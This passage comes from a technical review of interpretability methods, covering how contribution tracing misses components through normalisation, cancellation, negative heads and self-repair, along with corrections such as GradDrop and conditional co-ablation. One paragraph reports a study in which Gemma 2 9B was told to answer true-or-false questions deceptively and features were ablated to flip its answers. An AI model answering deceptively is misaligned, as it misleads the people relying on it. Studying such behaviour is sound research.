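If h has length 3 and v has length 4, this factor is 3/5. With two candidate tokens whose logits are 3 apart, the gap shrinks to 1.8. The same token remains more likely, but its probability falls from 95% to 86%.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that work this way in several language models. These neurons have unusually large weights, but they write mainly in directions that the final matrix maps to almost nothing.

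Methods that treat the normalisation factor as a constant, including direct logit scoring and attribution graphs, give a neuron that acts mainly through that factor a score near zero, however active it is. An ablation that recomputes the normalisation can detect the neuron, but only with a suitable output measure. On the IOI task, the ablation would change the logit difference and the probabilities but not the accuracy, because the same name would still have the higher logit.

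Whether these neurons count as large also depends on what is measured. Their output vectors can be long while their direct contributions to the logits are tiny, so a method that keeps the longest output vectors can include them while one that keeps the largest direct contributions leaves them out.

### The largest learned features

Many researchers trace learned features instead of raw activations. This should reduce the problem of constants, because most features are inactive on most inputs. Researchers usually learn these features with a sparse autoencoder, which is similar to a transcoder but reconstructs the activations at one point in the network instead of predicting a block's output from its input.

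Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained one with 1,024 features on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, at layer 9 and the last position of IOI sentences. Munigety then measured how much of the variance in the activations different sets of features could reproduce:

| Features kept | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Most active feature on each prompt | 25% |
| 10 most active features on each prompt | 84% |
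| 20 most active features on each prompt | 95% |
| 10 features most selective for the correct name | 21.2% |
| 15 features most selective for the correct name | 30.7% |

The features that track the answer therefore account for a minority of what is in the vector, so a ranking by size would mostly return other features. But the gap is partly due to the design of the comparison, which selects the most active features separately for each prompt while keeping the fifteen fixed. Each of the fifteen responds mainly to one name, so most are probably close to inactive on any given prompt. The comparison also measures only variance, so it doesn't show that the larger features have smaller effects on the answer.

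Ablating all fifteen selective features at once lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the correct name on 98.4% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the network has other routes to the answer.

A feature can stay almost as active when a prompt is reworded but have much less influence on the output. The most direct evidence comes from Munigety, who rephrased the prompts, for example by replacing "John gave" with "it was John who handed". The ten most selective features remained strongly active, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 before. But the average effect of ablating one of them, on prompts where its name was the answer, fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. For the feature that tracks "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08.

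Choosing features by selectivity instead of size was also unreliable. Among the ten features, more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is weak evidence, because the correlation weakens to about −0.24 without the two most selective features.

### Features that are often active

A feature's prominence can also be measured by how often it is active. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared this frequency with causal importance in 20 sparse autoencoders of four types. They had predicted a rank correlation above 0.70 but found 0.24 overall. In three types, including the standard design, the correlation was between −0.70 and −0.10, so features that were active less often were more likely to count as causal. In the fourth type, TopK, it was +0.74. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the most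 active features on each input. Sarkar and Deka attribute the positive correlation to this rule because it ties how often a feature is active to how large its activations are.

Sarkar and Deka call a feature causal if its activation multiplied by a gradient, averaged in absolute value over many inputs, passes a cut-off. They did not ablate every feature. On a test sample, this score agreed well with activation patching (a rank correlation of 0.84) but poorly with zero ablation (0.36) and mean ablation (0.19). The average also favours frequently active features, since a feature scores zero on any input where it is inactive. This makes the negative correlations more surprising, but they were measured with the gradient score and may not hold for ablation effects.

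Sarkar and Deka also compared autoencoders of different widths on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. With an autoencoder 64 times wider, 15.6 times as many features were ever appreciably active, but only 4.35 times as many were above the causal cut-off. This may be partly because a wider autoencoder can split one feature into several, each with a score below the cut-off.

A large activation can also be a poor guide to what caused it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a feature for despair in an image model. The feature was most active on a patch of background floor, but a pile of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture drove it. Attention had moved the information across the image. The researchers also rebuilt images patch by patch. Features were restored faster when patches were added in order of influence, estimated by tracing backwards,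 than when they were added in order of activation.

### When size does predict the effect

In one large study, more active features did have larger effects. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated each feature wherever it was active, measured the change in that word's logit, and compared it with the change from ablating other features of similar activation in the same autoencoder. Ablating the single-word features did significantly more damage in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder.

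In Gemma 2 2B, the difference between single-word features and the comparison features grew with activation. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the single-word feature always did more damage), it rose from 0.27–0.43 for the least active quarter to 0.69–0.83 for the most active. The typical effect was still small, with a median drop of 0.002 to 0.005 logits.

The comparison features were just as active, but ablating them barely changed the measured logit. Activation therefore predicted the effect of ablation only among features that already pointed towards the measured word. This is partly because Cho and colleagues measured only the logit of the single-word feature's own word, and the comparison features may well have affected the logits of other words.

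Size and direction also had to be combined in an experiment on truthfulness. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's activations whether a statement is true. They ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

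| How they chose the features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with activation | 17.6% |
| High rank for both alignment and gradient | 12.1% |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% |
| Gradient alone | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The amount removed from the residual stream was a poor guide to the effect on the model's answers. The set chosen by alignment alone removed 13.9% of the stream's length, while the set ranked highly on both alignment and gradient removed only 5.7% and flipped twice as many answers. Yet the best set was the one that took activation into account, because a feature that points in the right direction has little effect if it is barely active. Tiwari and colleagues tested one model at one layer, so the exact figures may not hold for other models or layers.

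In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) suppressed three features together in a small Qwen model. They compared the result with changes in random directions that altered the residual stream's length and angle by the same amount. Suppressing the features filled 7 of 72 completions with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random changes.

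A component's effect depends roughly on how far its value differs from the comparison value, multiplied by how strongly the output responds to that difference. Activation size approximates the difference only when the comparison value is near zero, which is also the condition for a contribution to equal an indirect effect. It doesn't measure the output's response, so it can rank components only if the output responds to them about equally. Single-word features compared on their own word's logit come close to meeting both conditions. Massive activations don't meet the first, and attention weights leave out the vector they multiply. The output responds to confidence neurons through the normalisation factor, so a score that holds this factor fixed will miss that response at any activation size.

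## What does tracing miss when contributions cancel?

When contributions cancel, tracing can miss components with large effects on the output, because their combined score is small. In the example network, patching m2 or m3 alone changes the output by 4, but patching both leaves it unchanged. A trace that scores them as a single unit, such as a layer, gives that unit a score of zero, though a trace that scores them separately can find them.

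Patching m2 alone reveals its effect only because m3 does not depend on it. Suppose m3 instead read m2's value and added its negative. Patching m2 would then also change m3, and the output would stay at 13. The indirect effect of m2 would be zero, even though its direct contribution would still be 4.

### Inconsistent mediation

A standard example of inconsistent mediation is a randomised trial of a programme to discourage high-school football players from using steroids. Overall, the programme reduced the players' intentions to use steroids, with a total effect of −0.139. But it also increased the number of reasons they had for using steroids, which was associated with stronger intentions. MacKinnon and colleagues estimated in 2000 that the indirect effect through these reasons was 0.042 and the direct effect was −0.181.

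The usual summary of such a result is the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. Here it is 0.042 / −0.139, or about −0.30, which cannot be a share because it is negative. The ratio also becomes unstable as the total effect approaches zero. In *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026) simulated a direct effect of 0.40 and an indirect effect of −0.38, so the true proportion mediated was −19. Across 10,000 simulated datasets, the estimates ranged from about −13,800 to 24,300.

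They propose two measures that divide by the combined size of the effects instead:

mediated magnitude share = |indirect effect| / (|direct effect| + |indirect effect|)

degree of suppression = 1 − |total effect| / (|direct effect| + |indirect effect|)

In the steroid trial, the combined size of the two effects is 0.181 + 0.042 = 0.223. The mediated magnitude share is 0.042 / 0.223, so the players' reasons account for about 19% of the combined size. The degree of suppression is 1 − 0.139 / 0.223, so about 38% of the combined size cancels. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. If the two effects have the same sign, the share equals the proportion mediated and the degree of suppression is zero.

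With several mediators, the denominator is the sum of all the absolute effects. In the example network this is 4 + 4 + 3 = 11:

| Mediator | Indirect effect | Proportion mediated | Mediated magnitude share |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m2 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| m3 | −4 | −1.33 | 0.36 |
| m4 | 3 | 1 | 0.27 |

The degree of suppression is 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73. Judged by the proportion mediated, m4 explains the whole difference between the inputs, even though the magnitude shares show that m2 and m3 each have a larger effect.

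Faithfulness is also a ratio to the total effect, so it has the same weakness. If the outputs for the two inputs barely differ, a small change to the circuit can move its faithfulness from a large positive number to a large negative one.

The new measures ignore signs, so Sium and colleagues recommend reporting them together with the effects. The measures also depend on how the analyst divides up the pathways. If we treat m2 and m3 as one mediator, its effect is zero and the degree of suppression falls from 0.73 to 0, although the network has not changed. A clinical trial usually has a few mediators that researchers chose in advance, but a neural network can be divided into layers, heads, neurons or paths, and each division can give a different amount of cancellation.

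### Cancellation within a single component

A component's own paths can cancel too. In the toy function d = a + b − ab from Liu and colleagues, again with zero as the baseline, the direct path from a contributes a and its path through the product contributes −ab/2. With a fixed at 1, the results depend on b:

| Value of b | Direct path from a | Path from a through the product | Contribution of a | Effect of a on the output when b is present |
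|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

When b is 2, the contribution of a is zero, so a trace that ranks inputs by their contributions would drop it. Yet patching a to zero raises the output from 1 to 2. The input a raises the output by 1 when b is absent and lowers it by 1 when b is present, and its contribution is the average of these two effects. When b is 1, patching a to zero doesn't change the output, even though a's contribution is 0.5. A zero on either measure alone therefore doesn't show that a is unimportant.

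The same thing happens in trained networks. Liu and colleagues looked for a "silent" neuron, one that is often active but contributes little, in their digit classifier with three hidden layers, and chose one in the first hidden layer. On images of a 3, this neuron is active but adds almost nothing to the logit for "3". Each of its paths to that logit passes through one of the 128 neurons in each of the next two layers, so there are 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths. Either all of these paths are weak, or some are strong but cancel out.

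The net contribution is the sum of all the path contributions, with their signs, and the gross contribution is the sum of their absolute values. The neuron has little net effect here because strong paths cancel. Its positive and negative contributions each add up to about as much as they do where the same neuron has a strong net effect, such as on the logits for "8" and "9". If every path were weak, the gross contribution would be small too.

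Patching supports this explanation. When the researchers patched all the neuron's positive paths together, the output changed by about the sum of their contributions, and the same was true of the negative paths. They repeated this for every combination of digit class and output logit. The positive and negative totals stayed similar whether the baseline was a black, grey, white or average image, although the small net contribution varied somewhat more.

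The researchers chose this neuron because it was silent, so we cannot infer from it how common cancellation is. They therefore measured the ratio of gross to net contribution for every neuron in the first hidden layer, across 100 combinations of digit class and logit. They calculated the ratio once from each neuron's 128 outgoing edges and once from its 16,384 paths. The ratio was roughly three times as high for paths as for edges, and its distributions were nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starting points.

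Splitting each edge's contribution into those of its paths can never reduce the gross total, so some increase was inevitable and the finding is its size. A gross-to-net ratio of r corresponds to a degree of suppression of 1 − 1/r, so a rise from 2 to 6, for example, would mean the cancelled share grew from 50% to 83%. A trace that scores edges would miss much of this cancellation even if it measured every edge perfectly.

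These are small networks, but larger image models provide similar evidence. Liu and colleagues took a vision transformer, which classifies images using attention heads, and grouped its paths by the heads they pass through in two chosen layers. When those were an early and a middle layer, the paths that passed through a head in each contributed little in total, because their positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled. The pattern of contributions also changed sign between images of the same class, so averaging over images could hide it further.

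Melander and colleagues studied ResNet-50, an image classifier in which each channel applies one filter across the whole image. They found that channels in early layers with large positive contributions at some locations also tended to have large negative ones at others. This tendency weakened in later layers. A trace that gives each channel a single net score is therefore more likely to underestimate channels in early layers, which a backward trace reaches last.

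Cancellation can be part of how a network computes its answer. Liu and colleagues point out that inhibitory pathways in the retina cancel excitation wherever the image is uniform, leaving a strong response only at edges. Tracing a cell's response to a uniform grey area would give a net contribution near zero, even though the pathways that cancel there are the ones that make the cell respond to edges.

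### When gradients offset each other

Attribution patching can also miss a component whose effect is not zero. The gradient it relies on adds up the effects of every route from the component to the output. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. This 10% error on one route reduces the score to a tenth of its true value, and the component may fall far down the ranking.

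Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, call such a component a false negative and propose a correction named GradDrop. It interrupts the cancellation by leaving out one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on both inputs and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Choose a layer and compute the gradients again, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This removes every route through the layer from the estimates.
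3. Repeat step 2 for each of the model's L layers, which gives L estimates for every component.
4. Add up the absolute values of a component's estimates and divide by L − 1.

In symbols, the score of a component m is

score(m) = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ_k |(m(x) − m(x')) · ∂y/∂m without layer k|, for k = 1, …, L

The divisor is L − 1 because leaving out the component's own layer removes all its routes, so one of the L estimates is always zero.

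Suppose the component in the example is in a 24-layer model and its indirect effect passes through just one later layer. Leaving out that later layer gives an estimate of 10. Leaving out the component's own layer gives 0, and leaving out each of the other 22 layers gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 2.2) / 23, or about 0.53. This is below the true effect of 1, but more than five times the original estimate. The correction gets weaker as the model gets deeper, because averaging over more layers gives less weight to the one informative estimate.

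GradDrop adds L backward passes to attribution patching, though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve this extra computation. The method still takes far less compute than patching each component individually, since a single prompt can involve billions of neuron-position pairs.

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to complete "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain", and the counterfactual prompt was about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. To check that cancellation was the reason, the researchers divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For three of the neurons that improved most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two fit the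 explanation well, because a direct effect several times the total means that other routes offset most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, effects along indirect routes must have cancelled each other.

GradDrop helped less in other settings. For attention heads, most of the improvement came from a separate correction, which recomputes attention weights instead of approximating them with a gradient. The missed components were also a small minority. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because a component whose effects nearly cancel on one pair often shows a clear effect on another. They recommend it for single prompt pairs but not for averages over a dataset.

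GradDrop does not fully solve exact cancellation either. An earlier node that supplies both m2 and m3 has effects of 4 and −4, so attribution patching correctly estimates a total effect of zero. If m2 and m3 were in different layers, leaving out either layer would leave the other effect, and GradDrop would give the node a positive score. If they were in the same layer, leaving out that layer would remove both effects, and the score would stay at zero. Even with a positive score, the node would be discarded in the final check, because Kramár and colleagues use their estimates to decide which components to patch first, and patching this node leaves the output at 13.

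### Heads that write against the answer

Some components in language models consistently lower the score of the correct answer. The best-known examples are in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues patched the direct connection from each attention head to the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the model's preference for the correct name. They called these heads name movers because the heads attend to a name in the sentence and copy it to the output. Patching two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, increased the preference for the correct name, so in a normal run these heads lower it.

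The two opposing heads also attend to names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by calculating what each head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five most suppressed tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. The researchers called these heads negative name movers and speculated that the heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit the training loss when a prediction is wrong.

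A later study of the layer-10 head found that it has a more general role. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined it on ordinary web text and described a mechanism with three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
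3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, including "war", more likely.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this suppression explains, the researchers kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages. This reduced head still produced 76.9% of the original's direct effect on the model's output probabilities.

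The sign of the head's contribution therefore depends on whether the copied token is correct. The head suppresses a wrong answer in "All's fair in love and", but in an IOI sentence the name that earlier heads copy is the right answer, and the head suppresses that too. Across ordinary text, the head improves the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues also found that it makes the model less overconfident, while most heads make it more so. This fits the hedging hypothesis, but they caution that the change in confidence may be a side effect of suppressing copies, and they don't know why such heads form during training.

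Tracing a single logit can miss this head even when the head helps the prediction. In the "love and war" example, the head makes "war" more likely by lowering the logit of "love", so its direct contribution to the logit of "war" could be close to zero. Tracing the logit of "war" minus the logit of "love" would give the head a positive score. This is another reason to trace differences between outputs, which also removes whatever raises both logits equally.

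The head also differs from m3 in the example network because its output depends on the contributions it opposes. Ablating the name movers weakens the model's prediction of the name, so the negative heads have less to suppress. This makes the ablation look less damaging than the name movers' direct contributions would suggest.

### Positive scores and absolute values

Methods that keep only positive scores leave out m3 and the negative name movers. Without m3, the example network outputs 17 instead of 13. A circuit with the name movers but without the negative heads would tend to prefer the correct name more strongly than GPT-2 small does. McDougall and colleagues warn that methods that find only positive components will not give faithful explanations.

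How much this omission matters depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know where the correct name comes from may need only the positive components. But explaining why the model gives that name a probability of 80% instead of 99% also requires the opposing components, which lower it. Predicting the model's behavior on a new input requires them too, because they may respond differently there. A benchmark that rewards higher performance will not reveal the omission, since leaving out the opposing components raises the score.

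Ranking by absolute value brings back components with large negative scores, such as m3. On IOI sentences, the negative heads rank near the top, because they have some of the largest direct effects on the logit difference. This is a simple and useful change, but it only works if the component's positive and negative effects have not already been added together. Compare three nodes that each have two routes to the output:

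| Effects along the two routes | Net effect | Gross effect | Degree of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The first node supplies both m2 and m3, and its net effect is zero. The absolute value of that effect is also zero, so the node ties with the third node, which does nothing. Similarly, a greedy trace that scores the silent neuron in the digit classifier by its net contribution will drop it, whether or not the trace takes absolute values, and will not go on to score the nodes that feed into it.

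Adding up the absolute values of the routes' contributions gives the gross effect, which separates the first node from the third. Influence scores in attribution graphs do something similar, so they can rank a node highly even when its effects cancel. But the gross effect is the same for the first node as for the second, whose effects reinforce each other. An analyst needs both the net and gross effects to tell all three nodes apart. The gross effect also depends on how finely the routes are divided, and calculating it over every path is practical only in small networks.

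Averaging over prompts can cancel effects in the same way. A head that adds 4 on half the prompts and subtracts 4 on the other half has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues measured this for IOI prompts with

cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σ effect| / Σ |effect|

where both sums run over the prompt pairs. This is the degree of suppression with prompts in place of pathways. They found that such cancellation is frequent, so they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. The disadvantage is that random errors no longer average out. A component whose estimates scatter around zero gets a positive score, and the score does not indicate whether a component helps or hurts.

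When a node's net effect on an input is zero, the most direct way to test for cancellation is to patch its routes separately. For the node that supplies m2 and m3, patching only its connection to m2 lowers the output from 13 to 9, while patching only its connection to m3 raises it to 17. Activation patching of the whole node would show no change. But someone has to choose which connections to test, and a ranking by net effect gives no reason to choose these.

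## What does tracing miss when several components can do the same job?

Tracing can miss a component that would take over if another one failed, because the backup may add almost nothing to the output in an ordinary run. When two components do the same job at the same time, a trace can find both, but it doesn't show that either would be enough alone. In the example network, a and b are both 3 on x, and m4 = max(a, b) passes a 3 to the output. The trace would look the same if m4 were the smaller of a and b, even though the network would then need both.

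### AND-like and OR-like arrangements

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways components can combine, called gates. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, like the smaller-of rule. An OR gate works if any input is present, like the maximum in m4. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, as the output y sums m1 to m4. Real components take continuous values, so they match these gates only approximately.

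As the two rules for m4 showed, corrupting one input breaks an AND gate but not an OR gate, while restoring one input turns an OR gate back on but not an AND gate. Chen and colleagues conclude that corrupting finds every input to AND and ADDER gates, while restoring finds every input to OR and ADDER gates. Most methods for finding circuits only corrupt inputs, so they tend to miss some inputs to OR gates.

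How much tracing misses depends on the search method. A search that removes edges one at a time keeps the last input it tests, as in the earlier example with a and b. A gradient estimate can miss every input. For example, the function d = a + b − ab is an OR gate when a and b are 0 or 1. When both are 1, the gradients for a and b are 1 − b = 0 and 1 − a = 0, so both inputs appear irrelevant.

A faithful circuit needs only one input per OR gate, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit will drop the others. Chen and colleagues therefore search twice, once by corrupting and once by restoring. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only corrupting finds it, to an OR gate if only restoring finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. The two searches must be equally strict, or some ADDER edges will appear in only one and be mistaken for AND or OR edges. In language models, the OR gates they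 found typically joined backup paths for the same function, while the AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task needed.

### Active duplicates and dormant backups

Searching in both directions finds a and b because both are active on x. A backup that is normally switched off is harder to find. Suppose that on x, b stays at 0 as long as a is 3, but rises to 3 if a falls to 0. On the counterfactual input, b is always 0. The size of each effect on the output is then:

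| Test | a and b both active | b is a dormant backup |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt a alone | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt b alone | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt both | 3 | 3 |
| Restore a alone | 3 | 3 |
| Restore b alone | 3 | 0 |

Restoring b no longer shows that it matters, because the value copied from the run on x is 0. A trace that reaches m4 identifies a, which supplies the whole 3, but gives b a score of zero. Of these tests, only corrupting a and b together shows that b matters, and nothing in the ordinary run gives a reason to test that pair.

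Single ablations miss both components in either arrangement, while a trace finds at least the component that did the job on x.

### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

Language models contain components much like the dormant version of b. To check whether they had missed any copies of GPT-2 small's three name mover heads, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

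The researchers then repeated path patching in the ablated model and found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads closely resembled the name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured the repeated name. The researchers chose the cut-off of eight, so the group has no sharp boundary.

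Faithfulness scores did not reveal that these heads were missing. The full circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, while a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, came within 0.1 of the model's. The two omissions may partly offset each other, because the backups raise the logit difference and the negative heads lower it.

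Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the full circuit and the model and comparing their logit differences. The two stayed close when the removed heads were a random group or all the heads of one type. But a greedy search for the most damaging groups found some whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. So the full circuit is far from complete, even though it includes the known backups.

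Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. Spare components help a network trained this way because they can do the work of parts that are switched off.

### The Hydra effect

A larger model trained without dropout also compensates for ablations. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each attention layer's direct effect, which is its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, with its total effect, which is the change in that logit after resample ablation of the layer.

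"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that, for most layers and prompts, a layer's direct effect on the answer's logit was larger than its total effect, the drop in that logit when the layer was ablated. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also disrupts the later layers that use its output. But later layers compensated for the ablated one, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

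Only part of this compensation came from other attention layers. Some late feed-forward blocks normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer was ablated. After ablations in early layers, later attention layers provided the larger share of the compensation, but after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from feed-forward blocks lowering the logit less.

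McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to separate these responses. In both, the output is the sum of a component with value u and a later component:

| Toy model | Later component, intact | Output, intact | Later component, first one ablated | Output, first one ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

Ablating the first component doesn't change the output of either the erasure model or the self-repair model. A trace of the ordinary run can still distinguish them. It can find the later component in the erasure model, where that component contributes −u, but not in the self-repair model, where it contributes nothing.

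These results show that dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favors networks that can work without them.

### How much of self-repair comes from normalisation?

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on general text, in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

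Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components restored almost nothing, while on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the change in logit.

Part of this compensation requires no reaction from any later head or feed-forward block. Ablating a head often makes the final vector shorter, so normalisation enlarges everything that remains:

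change in logit = (S/S' − 1) · logit + (S/S') · change in direct effect

where S and S' are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in length has therefore made up for more than half of the lost 0.5.

The choice of ablation affects how often the normalisation factor shrinks. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the factor shrank on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

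Rushing and Nanda find that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but in their discussion they say it explains up to around 30% of self-repair. These are different quantities. If self-repair restores 60% of a direct effect, for example, the 30% offset by normalisation is half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda also limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging, and they treat the result only as a rough indication, so it is evidence that normalisation matters but not a precise measure of how much.

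A second source is called anti-erasure, the response in McGrath's erasure model. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the final feed-forward layer, a few neurons often accounted for much of this response. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. Which neurons compensated most also changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

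Rushing and Nanda also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, so they don't act only as backups. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and an earlier head that does it also produces a signal that keeps later heads from doing it. Ablating the earlier head would remove that signal, and a later head would then do the job.

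Circuit discovery can usually still find the components with the largest effects when self-repair is incomplete. A few components usually have much larger effects than the rest, so they stay near the top of the ranking even after losing half their measured effect. The main risk is missing components near the cut-off, or components in narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete, as in IOI.

### Joint ablation in small transformers

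Removing several components together can do much more damage than their individual effects suggest. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Each transformer had four layers, with four attention heads and one feed-forward block per layer, for 20 components in total. Ye ran the experiment from ten random starting points, or seeds, one of which failed on reversal.

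Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights, and compared this ranking with how much accuracy fell when each component was mean-ablated. The average rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across seeds. Many heads in the second layer had large gradients but little individual effect on accuracy. In the sorting models, ablating one of these overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

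Ye describes this as 14 times the damage predicted from the individual results. But 3.1 points is the average for a single component, so the prediction for a group has to be multiplied by the number of components removed. Ye does not report that number with the joint test's results. Ye's description of the method mentions removing the top two in each class. If the joint test did that, the predicted damage is about 6 points, and the actual damage was seven times as large. Ye also counts 35 overrated attention heads across the ten sorting models, or 3.5 per model. If the joint test removed all of a model's overrated heads, the predicted damage is about 11 points, and the actual damage was four times as large. In a separate pruning test, removing the overrated components did only 25.4 points of damage.

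Even a ratio of four suggests redundancy, but the accuracy measure may inflate the ratio because an answer counts as correct only if every number in the list is right. Two ablations that each weaken the model slightly may leave most lists correct when done separately but cause at least one error in many lists when combined. The results also varied widely between models. In one, ablating a single component lowered accuracy by 9 points on average, and joint ablation lowered it by 14, less than twice the single drop. In another, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, while joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

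Ye's experiment uses weight gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change in a component's weights, so it does not test contribution tracing. Its joint ablation is still relevant to tracing because it shows that single ablations can greatly underestimate the combined effect of a group of components.

### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every group is impractical, but a researcher who already knows the main components can look for their backups directly. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this in four steps:

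1. Choose a primary set, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each other head separately in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate the primary set, then ablate each of the same heads in addition and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and rank the heads by the increase.

The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes over all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model. The method needs only two runs per candidate head, plus two that all the candidates share.

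In the example network, a is the primary set and the measure is the change in output. Ablating b changes the output by 0 before a is removed and by 3 afterwards, so b's score, the second effect minus the first, is 3. The score is the same whether b is an active duplicate or a dormant backup. Ablating m2 changes the output by 4 both times, so its score is 0. Subtracting the first effect keeps components that always matter from outranking the backups.

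Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to recognise from the intact model alone. Let the output be q + (1 − q)·b, where q is the primary component and b the backup. This equals q + b − qb, the same OR function as before. When q and b are both 1, the gradient for b is zero and ablating b changes nothing. Another component n that is also 1 but has no connection to the output has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as b, so any score that uses only these three quantities ranks b and n equally. Setting q to 0 distinguishes them, because the output then equals b.

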